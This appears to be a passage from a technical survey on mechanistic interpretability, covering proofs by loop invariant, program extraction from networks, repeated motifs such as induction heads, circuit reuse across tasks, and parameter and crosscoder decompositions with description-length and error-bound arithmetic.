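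The invariant is that before step t, the remembered value is at most 3(t − 1). This is true before step 1, when the value is 0. If it is true before step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the invariant also holds before step t + 1. The output after five steps is therefore at most 15. The proof requires analyzing only one copy of the network, so it would be no longer for 500 steps, although the bound would then be 1,500.

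On a small network for recognising speakers, this method verified a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling hadn't finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then tested six larger networks, with about 220 neurons each, to see whether changing the inputs by at most 0.01 could make the second most likely speaker rank above the first. In 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), the method proved that it could not, and in the rest it was inconclusive.

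The method succeeded less often over more steps. Its invariants let the bounds grow by a fixed amount per step, whereas the real values usually level off. A better invariant might fix this, but no algorithm can find a suitable one in every case.

### Extracting programs from recurrent networks

An invariant is easier to find if the network's hidden states have a clear meaning. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that looks for such a meaning automatically and turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program:

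1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights using a symmetry. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix, and undoing this wherever the network uses the state, leaves the outputs unchanged.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. It tabulates how each step changes the labels, searches for a short formula that fits the table, and puts the formula inside a loop.

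For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the latest digit of the sum and the carry. The program uses the addition method taught in school, working from right to left. At each step, it adds the next digit of each number to the carry. It outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is greater than 1.

It also has a very short proof. Every step satisfies

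b + c + d = output digit + 2 × new carry

and there are only eight combinations of b, c and d to check. It follows by induction that the output so far, plus the carry in its proper place, always equals the sum of the digits read so far. Eight checks therefore cover numbers of any length, while testing every pair of ten-digit binary numbers would take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. Michaud and colleagues verified the program with a loop invariant too, using a language called Dafny. They describe the result as covering any binary numbers, but their code fixes the length at ten digits.

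The proof covers only the program. To extend it to the network, one would have to show that a hidden state near one of the four cluster centres always moves to a state at least as near to the correct next centre. Otherwise, small errors could build up over many steps.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The benchmark left out tasks that the networks failed to learn. Some of MIPS's failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the table, and others from networks that stored information in continuous quantities instead of distinct states. The labelling step also scales badly because it tries every assignment of bits to clusters, which means 24 for two bits and about 21 trillion for four.

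Later work extends program extraction to transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a transformer designed for the purpose and reports programs of 22 to 31 lines for simple tasks such as adding the last two numbers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts from ordinary small transformers trained on formal problems. When a transformer also works on inputs longer than those it was trained on, the method often recovers a short program from it.

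AI models can now do some of this themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra translated networks that play the video game Breakout into code that matched them in every game state tested. But AI models had written those networks' weights directly, and the two best players used only 4% and 6% of their weights. A trained network used nearly all of its weights, which probably makes it much harder to translate.

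### Does every loop do the same job?

Each loop of a looped language model might repeat one step of an algorithm, and small looped models can work this way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to multiply a list of permutations and give the running product at every position. The models worked along the list at a steady speed that depended on the number of loops in training. They solved one position per loop when trained with as many loops as items, two with half as many loops, and four with a quarter as many.

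The same weights can also perform different computations. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained models to follow a path through a graph for eight steps. The same model advanced one node per loop on some inputs and two on others. They then froze a model's weights and trained a linear layer to adjust the state entering one extra loop. One adjustment made the loop advance one node with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two with 98.2% accuracy. The adjustments worked largely by changing where the attention heads attended. An explanation of this loop can describe its weights once, but it must also cover which states lead to which move.

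Full-size looped language models show a mixture of the two. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four of them and found that each loop goes through a similar sequence of stages. In most of the models, these stages resemble those of an ordinary transformer from its first layer to its last. Each layer's attention patterns also stay similar from loop to loop.

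Wang and Reid studied Huginn and Ouro, two models that run the same layers in repeated loops. They measured how a small change at one layer affects later ones, on average. A layer's effect at the end of the same loop was nearly identical in every loop, with a similarity of 0.9991 for Huginn and 0.885 for Ouro, where 1 is a perfect match. Random pairs of layers in Ouro scored 0.555. But when they measured the effect on Ouro's final output, two uses of the same layer were no more alike than uses of any two layers.

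The contents of the state also change between loops. When Ouro was given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, its first loop represented only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and remained through the last two. Such readings call for some caution, because *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that what researchers could decode from Huginn's states varied greatly with the layer and the decoding method.

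Similarity between loops can also be misleading. Once a model's state stops changing, every further loop looks the same, whatever the earlier loops did. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend examining the earlier loops, which still change the state.

An inductive proof also depends on the settled state, because a correct answer has to stay correct through any further loops. Three of the four models that Blayney and colleagues tested settled into a stable cycle, in which each layer's state hardly changed from one loop to the next. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, and its stages changed when it ran for more loops than in training. These results come from a sample of inputs, so they suggest an invariant but don't prove one. Some small models clearly lack one. On lists of 32 permutations, one group of models that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 97% accuracy after 16 loops but fell to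 78% after 48.

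## Repeated motifs: similar circuits learned more than once

The copies of a motif match only approximately, unlike the exact copies that weight sharing produces. An explanation can still describe the motif once and list where it occurs. Whether this is shorter than describing every copy separately depends on how much the copies differ.

### The break-even point

Suppose a motif occurs n times, and describing the pattern takes P bits. Each copy also needs a pointer of a bits, which gives its location and any settings, and d bits for its deviations from the pattern. Describing one copy from scratch would take F bits. The shared description is shorter if

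P + n(a + d) < nF

or, equivalently, if n > P ÷ (F − a − d). This assumes that a + d is less than F. Otherwise, no number of copies is enough.

In this example, each attention head has 200,000 weights of 16 bits each, so F is 3.2 million bits. The pattern is one typical head, which also takes 3.2 million bits, and each pointer is allowed 100 bits. The table compares two sizes of deviation for 14 such heads, which take 44.8 million bits when listed separately.

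| Deviation per weight | Deviation per head (bits) | Heads needed to save anything | Total for 14 heads (bits) | Compared with separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 800,000 | 2 | 14.4 million | 3.1 times shorter |
| 15 bits | 3,000,000 | 17 | 45.2 million | 0.9% longer |

Two copies are enough for a shared pattern to shorten the description if their deviations from it are small. If the deviations are large, even 14 copies don't save enough to offset the length of describing the pattern itself, and thousands would shorten the description by only about 6%. If the heads' weights are unrelated, the differences between them are as large as the weights themselves, so sharing never helps.

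### Induction heads

The best-known motif in language models is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the second half of a two-step circuit. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Curie" records that "Marie" came before. When "Marie" reappears, the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes its token, "Curie", more likely to come next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it replaces a large table of specific phrases.

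Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed early in models of every size with more than one layer. To identify these heads, they showed each model a sequence of random tokens twice. They counted a head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability. They tested behaviour because analysing weights becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. The heads they counted therefore behave similarly, but their weights may not be similar.

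Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, used a similar test to measure how often the motif repeats in newer models. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and counted the heads that gave the right token more than 30% of their attention on average. On sequences of 128 tokens, ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads.

They also trained models with a built-in copying component. It scores every earlier position in the text and can predict the token at any of them, while a gate controls how much the model relies on the component. These models had only four induction heads and usually relied mostly on one, yet they copied repeated sequences better. The component increased the parameter count by about 0.5%. Much of the repetition in ordinary models is evidently unnecessary for the task, and building the motif into the architecture replaces many approximate copies with one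 exact component. This doesn't help explain models already trained without it.

### The same function with different weights

Circuits can behave similarly without having similar weights, and d is small only when the weights are similar. For example, *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks* (Liao, Liu and Tegmark, 2023) studies networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers using 48 hidden neurons. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute |x|, so one would expect the same small circuit to appear 16 times.

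They generated some of the networks with a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, here with a penalty on complexity. Some of the results used the expected circuit. More of them used a version of |x| = 2ReLU(x) − x, which needs one neuron per number and could share a single extra neuron to subtract the total, so 17 neurons would be enough instead of 32. (The networks used a smooth function similar to ReLU and were only approximately correct.)

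Ordinary training gave a lower error but no clear pattern. Liao and colleagues' best guess is that each number had its own group of up to five neurons, with various signs, while the remaining neurons connected to all the numbers with random strengths. If so, the network computed 16 similar functions with 16 different sets of weights. "It takes the absolute value of each number" would be a correct summary, but knowing it would barely reduce the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

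Comparing weights entry by entry can also exaggerate the differences. In the original transformer design, a head's attention scores depend on the product of two matrices, one for queries and one for keys. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse changes nearly every weight but leaves the scores the same. A fair comparison has to undo such changes first.

Direct comparisons of weights in large models have found similarity between both adjacent and non-adjacent layers. *DOCS* (2025) reports that neighbouring layers of open language models have similar weights, and that the similarity falls with distance. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) studied thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters and found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. These results are compatible because there are far more non-adjacent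 pairs to count. A model with 32 layers has 465 non-adjacent pairs and 31 adjacent ones, a ratio of 15, so most of the highly similar pairs would be non-adjacent even if similarity did not depend on distance.

Similar layers may still be hard to compress together. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) tried to exploit structure shared between the weights of different layers, but reports a negative result at the compression level it tested. The paper suggests that matrices within one layer may be a better target because they receive the same input, and that matching activations across layers may work better than matching weights.

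A shared function can still shorten an explanation that doesn't try to restore the weights. For a human reader, one account of induction and a list of 14 heads is much shorter than 14 separate accounts. In a proof, instead of writing 14 arguments, researchers could write one general argument that any head continues a repeated sequence if it puts enough attention on the right token and has a strong enough effect on the output. That argument belongs to the mathematical part of the proof, which Gross and colleagues don't count toward its length. The verifier would still have to compute the attention and the effect for each of the 14 heads from that head's own weights.

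### What a shared label can hide

A single functional label for attention heads may also cover several functions. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in its sixth layer, numbered 5.1 and 5.5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most strongly attributed to each. Head 5.1 appeared to specialise in long prefixes, continuing a sequence only after at least two consecutive tokens matched, while head 5.5 mostly needed a single match.

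The difference matters in ordinary text. Suppose an article mentions the "New York Times" and then "York Minster", and continues with "New York". A match on "York" alone supports both "Times" and "Minster", but a match on "New York" supports only "Times". The label "induction head" fits both heads, so an explanation that stops there loses this distinction. Here the repair is cheap, because the length of the prefix is a setting that takes a few bits per head. (The evidence is a qualitative reading of twenty features, so there may be other differences.)

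Some differences between instances of a motif can't be described by changing a setting. In Redwood Research's tests, the simple account of induction heads preserved little of a model's performance until it included several more paths. A head can also perform unrelated functions. Removing head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small increased the loss much more than removing other heads in its layer, both on copying digits and on completing web addresses. A pointer to a copying motif would then explain only part of what the head's weights do, and the rest would need its own description.

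The boundaries between labels also depend partly on thresholds. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. The top 2% of heads on one measure were mostly not in the top 2% on the other, but in most models they still scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on it. Either label therefore omits something the head does to a lesser degree.

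Heads in the same layer are not necessarily copies of one another either. *HydraHead* (2026) compared all 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers of 16 heads) and found that most layers had at least one pair of heads whose outputs pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This leaves open whether heads in different layers resemble each other, and for many induction heads, any similar head would have to be in a different layer.

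The objection is therefore correct, but it matters more for some motifs than others. A direct test would replace every induction head in a model with one shared pattern and its settings, then measure the drop in performance to see how much the label "induction head" leaves out.

### Components reused across tasks

A network can also use one component for several tasks. Unlike a motif, such a component has only one set of weights, so there is no deviation to record. Reuse can't shorten the list of weights, which already contains the component only once, but it can shorten a collection of explanations, one for each task.

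In the early 2020s, researchers often explained one task at a time by finding its circuit, the small set of components most responsible for the model's answer. Critics objected that if every task had its own circuit, a full set of explanations would be no simpler than the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether two tasks share circuit components in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to predict "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one.

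They swapped the activations of individual heads between inputs to see which heads affected the answer. Both tasks involve similar steps. Some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and this information influences a group of mover heads, which copy a word from the text into the answer. Of the 32 heads that mattered most to either task, 25 (78%) mattered to both. Four mattered only to the first task: three inhibition heads, which keep the mover heads from attending to certain words, and one head that lowers the score of the word it attends to. Three heads that gather information about the question mattered only to the second. Two separate explanations would describe 29 + 28 = 57 heads, while a shared one would describe 32 and refer back to them.

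An intervention supported the idea of a common mechanism. When Merullo and colleagues forced the four heads missing from the second circuit to attend to the wrong colours, as they would in the first task, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so this doesn't show that the model could have solved the task alone. But the mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the first task predicted.

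Two circuits can overlap heavily by chance, or because some components may be necessary for almost every task. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads involved in sycophancy and lying, tests the raw overlap against what chance would produce. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so random sets of 29 and 28 would share about two, far fewer than 25. But an overlap well above chance could still come from components that almost every task needs.

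Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested that possibility on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They identified circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, then disabled one task's circuit and measured the damage to each task. With one circuit-finding method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Components that recur across tasks may therefore be general-purpose, in which case they aren't evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

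This criticism applies only partly to Merullo and colleagues' 78%. They counted only attention heads, and they found essentially no overlap with a circuit other researchers had described for comparing numbers. In Li and Subramani's case study of Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, a common way for a head to do nothing.

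Circuits made of smaller components were more specific to their task but less consistent across examples. For circuits made of individual neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than disabling another task's. But on average, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered in at least half of the examples. For attention heads and MLP layers, that figure was 78% to 89%, depending on the method. Features found with sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where they were tested.

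An explanation based on whole components can therefore describe each component once for all tasks, but a complete description of an MLP layer is enormous. An explanation based on neurons has small pieces but may need a different list of neurons for nearly every example. Averaging scores over a set of examples can hide these differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods do this and return one circuit, which assumes without testing that the model treats all the examples the same way.

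The results also depend on the method. In Li and Subramani's tests, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that circuits can be reused, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

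### Charging for a component once

A measure of complexity should reward an explanation for describing a reused component only once. Gauderis and colleagues represent an explanation as a diagram of boxes connected by wires, where each box is a piece of the network's computation. Its structural complexity is

L(diagram) + the sum of L(box) over the different boxes in it

To illustrate this, they use a classifier that turns 64 features into scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. As a single box with one input wire and one output wire, the classifier takes 2,096 bits, of which 2,048 are for its 4 × 64 weights and 48 are for the box and wires. Splitting the classifier into smaller boxes reduces the total to 1,824 bits, and removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744.

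No box occurs twice in this example, and Gauderis and colleagues don't discuss repeated boxes directly, but their definition implies how to count them. The sum runs over the set of different boxes, so a second use adds to the length of the diagram but not to the sum. If a larger model reused the box with 4 × 64 weights, the second use would add about 48 bits for the extra box and its wires, and the 2,048 bits for its contents would count only once.

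This holds only if the diagram marks both uses as the same box. If two boxes differ in a single weight, the measure counts both in full. An analyst can avoid this by splitting each near-copy into a common box and a small box of corrections. The score then has the same form as the break-even formula, with the common box as the pattern and the wiring as the pointers.

Alternatively, near-copies that differ by less than the chosen tolerance could all use one box without corrections, but the explanation would then describe only an idealised model.

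### Patterns that recur in different models

If separately trained networks develop the same motifs, researchers can describe each motif once and use the description for many models. In the earlier examples, the networks that find the largest of four numbers all used one mechanism, and a retrained image model developed many of InceptionV1's families of features. But the explanation of permutation networks worked well for only about half of those networks.

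The clearest example in language models is induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues found in models of many sizes. Larger circuits can recur too. Researchers first described the circuit for the Matthew and Robert task in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found all of its parts in GPT-2 Medium. The two circuits differ in the heads that lower a word's score. In GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to all the names. GPT-2 Medium's circuit has one such head, which attends only to the repeated name and is the most important head in the circuit.

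When a pattern recurs across models, researchers can add it to a common catalogue, which becomes part of the language they use to describe every model. The recurrence doesn't shorten any single model's description by itself, but the catalogue lets researchers spread the pattern's description length, P in the break-even formula, over all the copies in all the models. They must still describe each copy's deviations separately, so a catalogue is most useful for patterns with long descriptions and small deviations.

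### Imposing repetition during training

One can train a network so that it must have repeated patterns, instead of searching for them. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues do this in Mosaic-of-Motifs, whose formula for the length of exact copies appeared earlier. After each training step, the method cuts the weights into small blocks and forms a catalogue from a random selection of them plus a block of zeros. It then replaces every block with the closest one in the catalogue.

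The table shows results for a catalogue with one entry for every 20 blocks. The factor in brackets is how many times shorter the description is guaranteed to be, compared with storing 32 bits per weight. The last two networks were already trained when Bakhtiarifard and colleagues fine-tuned them under the constraint.

| Network | No constraint | Blocks of 2 weights | Blocks of 4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
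| Small MLP, accuracy | 56.4% | 56.6% (3.5) | 55.7% (6.3) |
| ResNet20, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.6% (4.0) | 87.7% (7.0) |
| Tiny-ViT, accuracy | 86.6% | 87.0% (3.0) | 85.9% (5.5) |
| Swin-B, 86 million weights, accuracy | 90.4% | 90.4% (2.5) | 81.7% (4.7) |
| SmolLM2, 360 million weights, perplexity (lower is better) | 9.55 | 9.86 (2.4) | 15.38 (4.4) |

Blocks of two weights reduced performance little or not at all. Blocks of four noticeably harmed most of the networks, and harmed the two largest the most.

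These blocks are much too small to be circuits. SmolLM2 has about 180 million pairs of weights, so its catalogue contains about nine million pairs, and each pointer takes 24 bits. A pair that originally took 64 bits now takes about 27, including about three for its share of the catalogue. Pointers therefore make up nearly 90% of the description, which doesn't indicate what any of the pairs do.

Plain rounding can save more. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32 makes the description eight times shorter, and with training adapted to the rounding, Tiny-ViT kept 86.9% accuracy and ResNet20 kept 91.8%. For SmolLM2, 8-bit weights made the description four times shorter and gave a perplexity of 10.89, much better than blocks of four at a similar length. Much of the saving from small blocks may therefore come from discarding unnecessary precision.

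Training seems to make use of the repetition. In a version of Tiny-ViT with blocks of four, the most common tenth of the catalogue filled 22% of the places after one pass through the training data and 35% after 200. Shorter pointers for common blocks could exploit this, so the guaranteed factors are probably conservative.

The experiment shows that networks can perform well when their weights contain many exact copies. The method creates those copies, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks contain them, and it can't find the motifs in an existing model. Fine-tuning that model under the constraint would produce a different model.

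## Modules: explaining parts separately and bounding their interactions

A network can have a short explanation even if no two of its parts are alike, as long as the parts work independently. The effort needed to explain and check the network is then the sum of the effort needed for each part. If the parts affect one another, the total becomes a product instead of a sum, because each part may behave differently for every combination of what the others are doing.

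### When costs add

Suppose a network has ten parts, each with 100 possible states. The number of cases a verifier must check depends on how many parts interact at once.

| How the parts interact | Calculation | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| In pairs | 45 pairs × 100² | 450,000 |
| In threes | 120 triples × 100³ | 120 million |
| All together | 100¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

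Checking every pair of parts takes 450 times as long as checking each part alone, but checking every combination would take about 200 trillion times as long as checking every pair.

The verifier also has to establish which row applies. If the connections between parts are small but not exactly zero, as is usual in trained networks, it has to bound their effect. Suppose the right answer scores at least 0.5 higher than any other when the parts work alone, and each of the 45 pairs can reduce this margin by at most 0.01. The total reduction is then at most 0.45, so the network is always right. If each pair could reduce the margin by 0.02, the total could reach 0.9 and the proof would fail, even if the network never made a mistake. With 20 parts there are 190 pairs, so the proof works only if the bound for each pair is below about 0.0026.

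Since neurons, attention heads and layers often aren't the right modules, researchers have looked for better ones in both the weights and the activations.

### Splitting the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method writes a network's list of N weights as a sum of components, each also a list of N numbers, so a component can extend over several neurons, heads or layers. In the paper's example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, but one component could contain everything involved. Subtracting that component should leave the output unchanged on text that has nothing to do with the sky.

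There are endless ways to write a list as a sum. The method looks for a good one by minimising three losses together:

- Faithfulness: the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality: the difference between the network's output on an input and the output of a network built from only the k components that matter most for that input.
- Simplicity: an approximation of the total rank of the matrices in those k components.

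A low-rank matrix can be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output. If it has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 2,000 numbers are enough to specify its million entries. Each additional rank adds about 2,000 more.

The losses rule out the trivial answers. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and uses only one component per input, but that component isn't simple. If every weight is its own component, the components are simple, but nearly every input needs a huge number of them. Braun and colleagues derive the losses from the minimum description length principle, applied to the components used on each input rather than to the entire list.

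To choose the k components, the method runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. These estimates are called attributions. Removing the components in every possible combination would be more accurate but would take far too many runs.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One network compresses 40 input features into ten numbers and then reconstructs them, which is known as superposition. Its weight matrix has rank at most ten, so a singular value decomposition could find at most ten components. The new method found a component for each of the 40 features. These components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 6.5% too short.

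Another network computes x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs using only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The method found a component for each function. In a test modelled on causal scrubbing, the researchers removed half of the components. The error hardly rose if they kept the components for the active inputs, but rose sharply otherwise. A few components partly computed a second function. When the 50 neurons were split between two layers, the components spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

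### A longer list, a shorter account of each input

The network with 100 functions has 100,000 weights in its MLP layer. If each component has rank one in both of the layer's matrices, describing one component takes 2,100 numbers. Describing all 100 takes 210,000, more than twice as many as listing the weights. But explaining an input with one active feature requires only one component, which takes about 2% as many numbers as the full list of weights.

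A proof may still benefit from this, as with crosscoders, but the components don't provide one by themselves. A verifier would have to show, for each input, that the unused components have no effect, and the toy experiments only tested this on samples.

The method can also use a lot of memory. Each component can take as much as the entire network, so in the worst case memory grows with the square of the number of weights, which is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for a network with 67 million weights. The method is sensitive to its settings too, and Braun and colleagues considered it suitable only for toy models.

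*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used less computation because it split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces. A mechanism that spans several matrices then consists of several pieces, which an analyst can group afterwards if they tend to be active together. Researchers applied this version to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small, but not to a full language model.

### Decomposing a small language model

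In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a full language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. They decomposed the roughly 28 million weights outside the token embeddings. Their method trains an auxiliary network to predict how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. It should be possible to weaken or remove any combination of the pieces with importance 0 without changing the output.

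This is much stricter than requiring the network to still work when all of them are removed. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important. Checking every combination is impossible, so the 2025 version sampled combinations at random, and the 2026 version also searches for those that do the most damage.

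The 24 weight matrices had room for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were ever noticeably important. An average token used 205 pieces. Each piece takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 9,972 pieces take between 15 and 38 million numbers, roughly as many as the weights they describe. Restoring the weights exactly also requires the leftover differences, another 28 million numbers. The pieces for one token take only 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the weights.

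The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces without the leftover differences. The last column gives the share of total training computation the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
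| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model keeps most of its ability with about 2% of its active pieces, but it loses much of what it learned in the last stretch of training. That stretch takes most of the training computation, although it improves the loss only slightly.

A proof would have to hold for the worst combination, and the results there are poor. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces raised the divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, since a decomposition can be mechanistically faithful without it. That may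 be right for understanding a model, but a verifier can't ignore a combination without a reason to exclude it.

Better evidence that the pieces reflect the network itself comes from varying the method's capacity. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method between half and four times its usual capacity, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, a rival method that approximates each MLP layer with a set of features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed. A method that splits a broad feature into ever narrower ones can lengthen an explanation indefinitely without finding anything new.

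The decomposition also gives an exact count of some interactions. Because attention scores come from multiplying queries by keys, the pieces of the query and key matrices contribute in pairs. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs. One of these pairs is largely responsible for attention to the last few tokens in several heads. Removing its contribution destroyed that attention in every head that had attended substantially to those tokens. Explaining each head separately would have meant describing the same mechanism repeatedly.

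Both pieces in that pair are important at nearly every token. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant guessed that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. The method tells modules apart by finding inputs that need one but not the other, so modules that are always needed together look like a single module.

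When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Still, the 67-million-weight model seems to be the largest that anyone has fully decomposed. A later case study, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reused the same model. Methods based on activations have been applied to much larger models. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting three billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights.

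### Splitting the activations

A crosscoder is used to look for modules in the activations. It turns the activations from many layers into one list of feature strengths, u, and sets all but the strongest few to zero. A separate matrix for each layer then turns u back into approximate activations. Because every layer shares the same list, the list amounts to a claim about the entire computation, that if these features are present at the start, they lead to those activations at the end.

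The proof scheme outlined in *Interactions between crosscoder features* builds on that claim. The proof includes the feature strengths for every text in a collection, and the work of finding them doesn't count toward its length. For each text, the verifier then does the following:

1. It decodes the features to the last layer and computes the loss that they imply, skipping the layers in between.
2. It decodes them to the first layer and measures how far the result is from the real starting activations.
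3. It bounds how far apart the real and decoded activations can be by the last layer.

The last step goes one layer at a time. If the error before a layer is at most ε, the error after it is at most

Kε + T

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. T is the new error at this layer, which arises because the crosscoder describes the layer's effect imperfectly. If the starting error is 0.1 and every layer has K = 2 and T = 0.1, the bound grows to 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1 over four layers. With K = 1, it would reach only 0.5.

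Computing T for every text requires running every text through the layer, which saves no computation. The scheme therefore divides T into one term for each feature and a term for interactions. A feature's term compares the layer's response to that feature alone with what the crosscoder decodes. This term depends only on the feature and its strength, so the verifier can compute it once and look it up for every text. If features never interacted, the total computation would grow with the number of features instead of the number of texts.

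### One strong feature at each neuron

Features interact in an MLP layer because several of them feed the same neuron and ReLU acts on their sum. For each neuron, the scheme chooses the feature that contributes most, calculates the neuron's response to that feature alone, and treats the rest as error. Adding b to the input of ReLU changes its output by at most |b|, so the error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other contributions.

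For example, suppose four features contribute 3, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a neuron. The absolute values sum to 4, so the strongest feature has a 75% share. Neglecting the other three causes an error of at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, although here they cancel and the true error is zero. To get the effect on the layer's output, the verifier multiplies each neglected contribution by the size of the neuron's output weights. Apart from a scaling factor for comparing layers, this product is the paper's measure of how strongly two features interact at a neuron.

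Filan asked Gross why considering pairs was enough, when three or five features might combine in some unexpected way. Gross replied that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Without pairs, a verifier couldn't take into account which feature is strongest, and would have to treat every feature as the strongest. With 100 active features, each would then have 99 error terms at full strength. Pairs are a sensible default, and researchers can examine groups of three or four wherever the error remains large.

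The researchers tried the scheme on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Their crosscoder had 1,536 features, with about 20 active at a time. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's input, so the contributions that the scheme treated as error totaled more than twice the one it kept.

They then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on every contribution except the strongest.

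| Strongest feature's average share | Increase in the crosscoder's reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | none |
| 60% | almost none |
| 80% | about 20% |
| 92% | about 25% |

The language model's weights stayed the same, so much of the apparent mixing at its neurons came from the ordinary crosscoder's choice of features. A different choice was nearly as accurate and matched the neurons much better. When a language model generated and tested descriptions of the new features, they were about as easy to interpret as the ordinary crosscoder's.

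To check how much the strongest features contributed to performance, the researchers removed all the others at each neuron in one middle layer. With a moderate penalty, the strongest feature alone retained 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty made the second-strongest feature almost irrelevant, but the full crosscoder then recovered only half as much performance as it did without a penalty.

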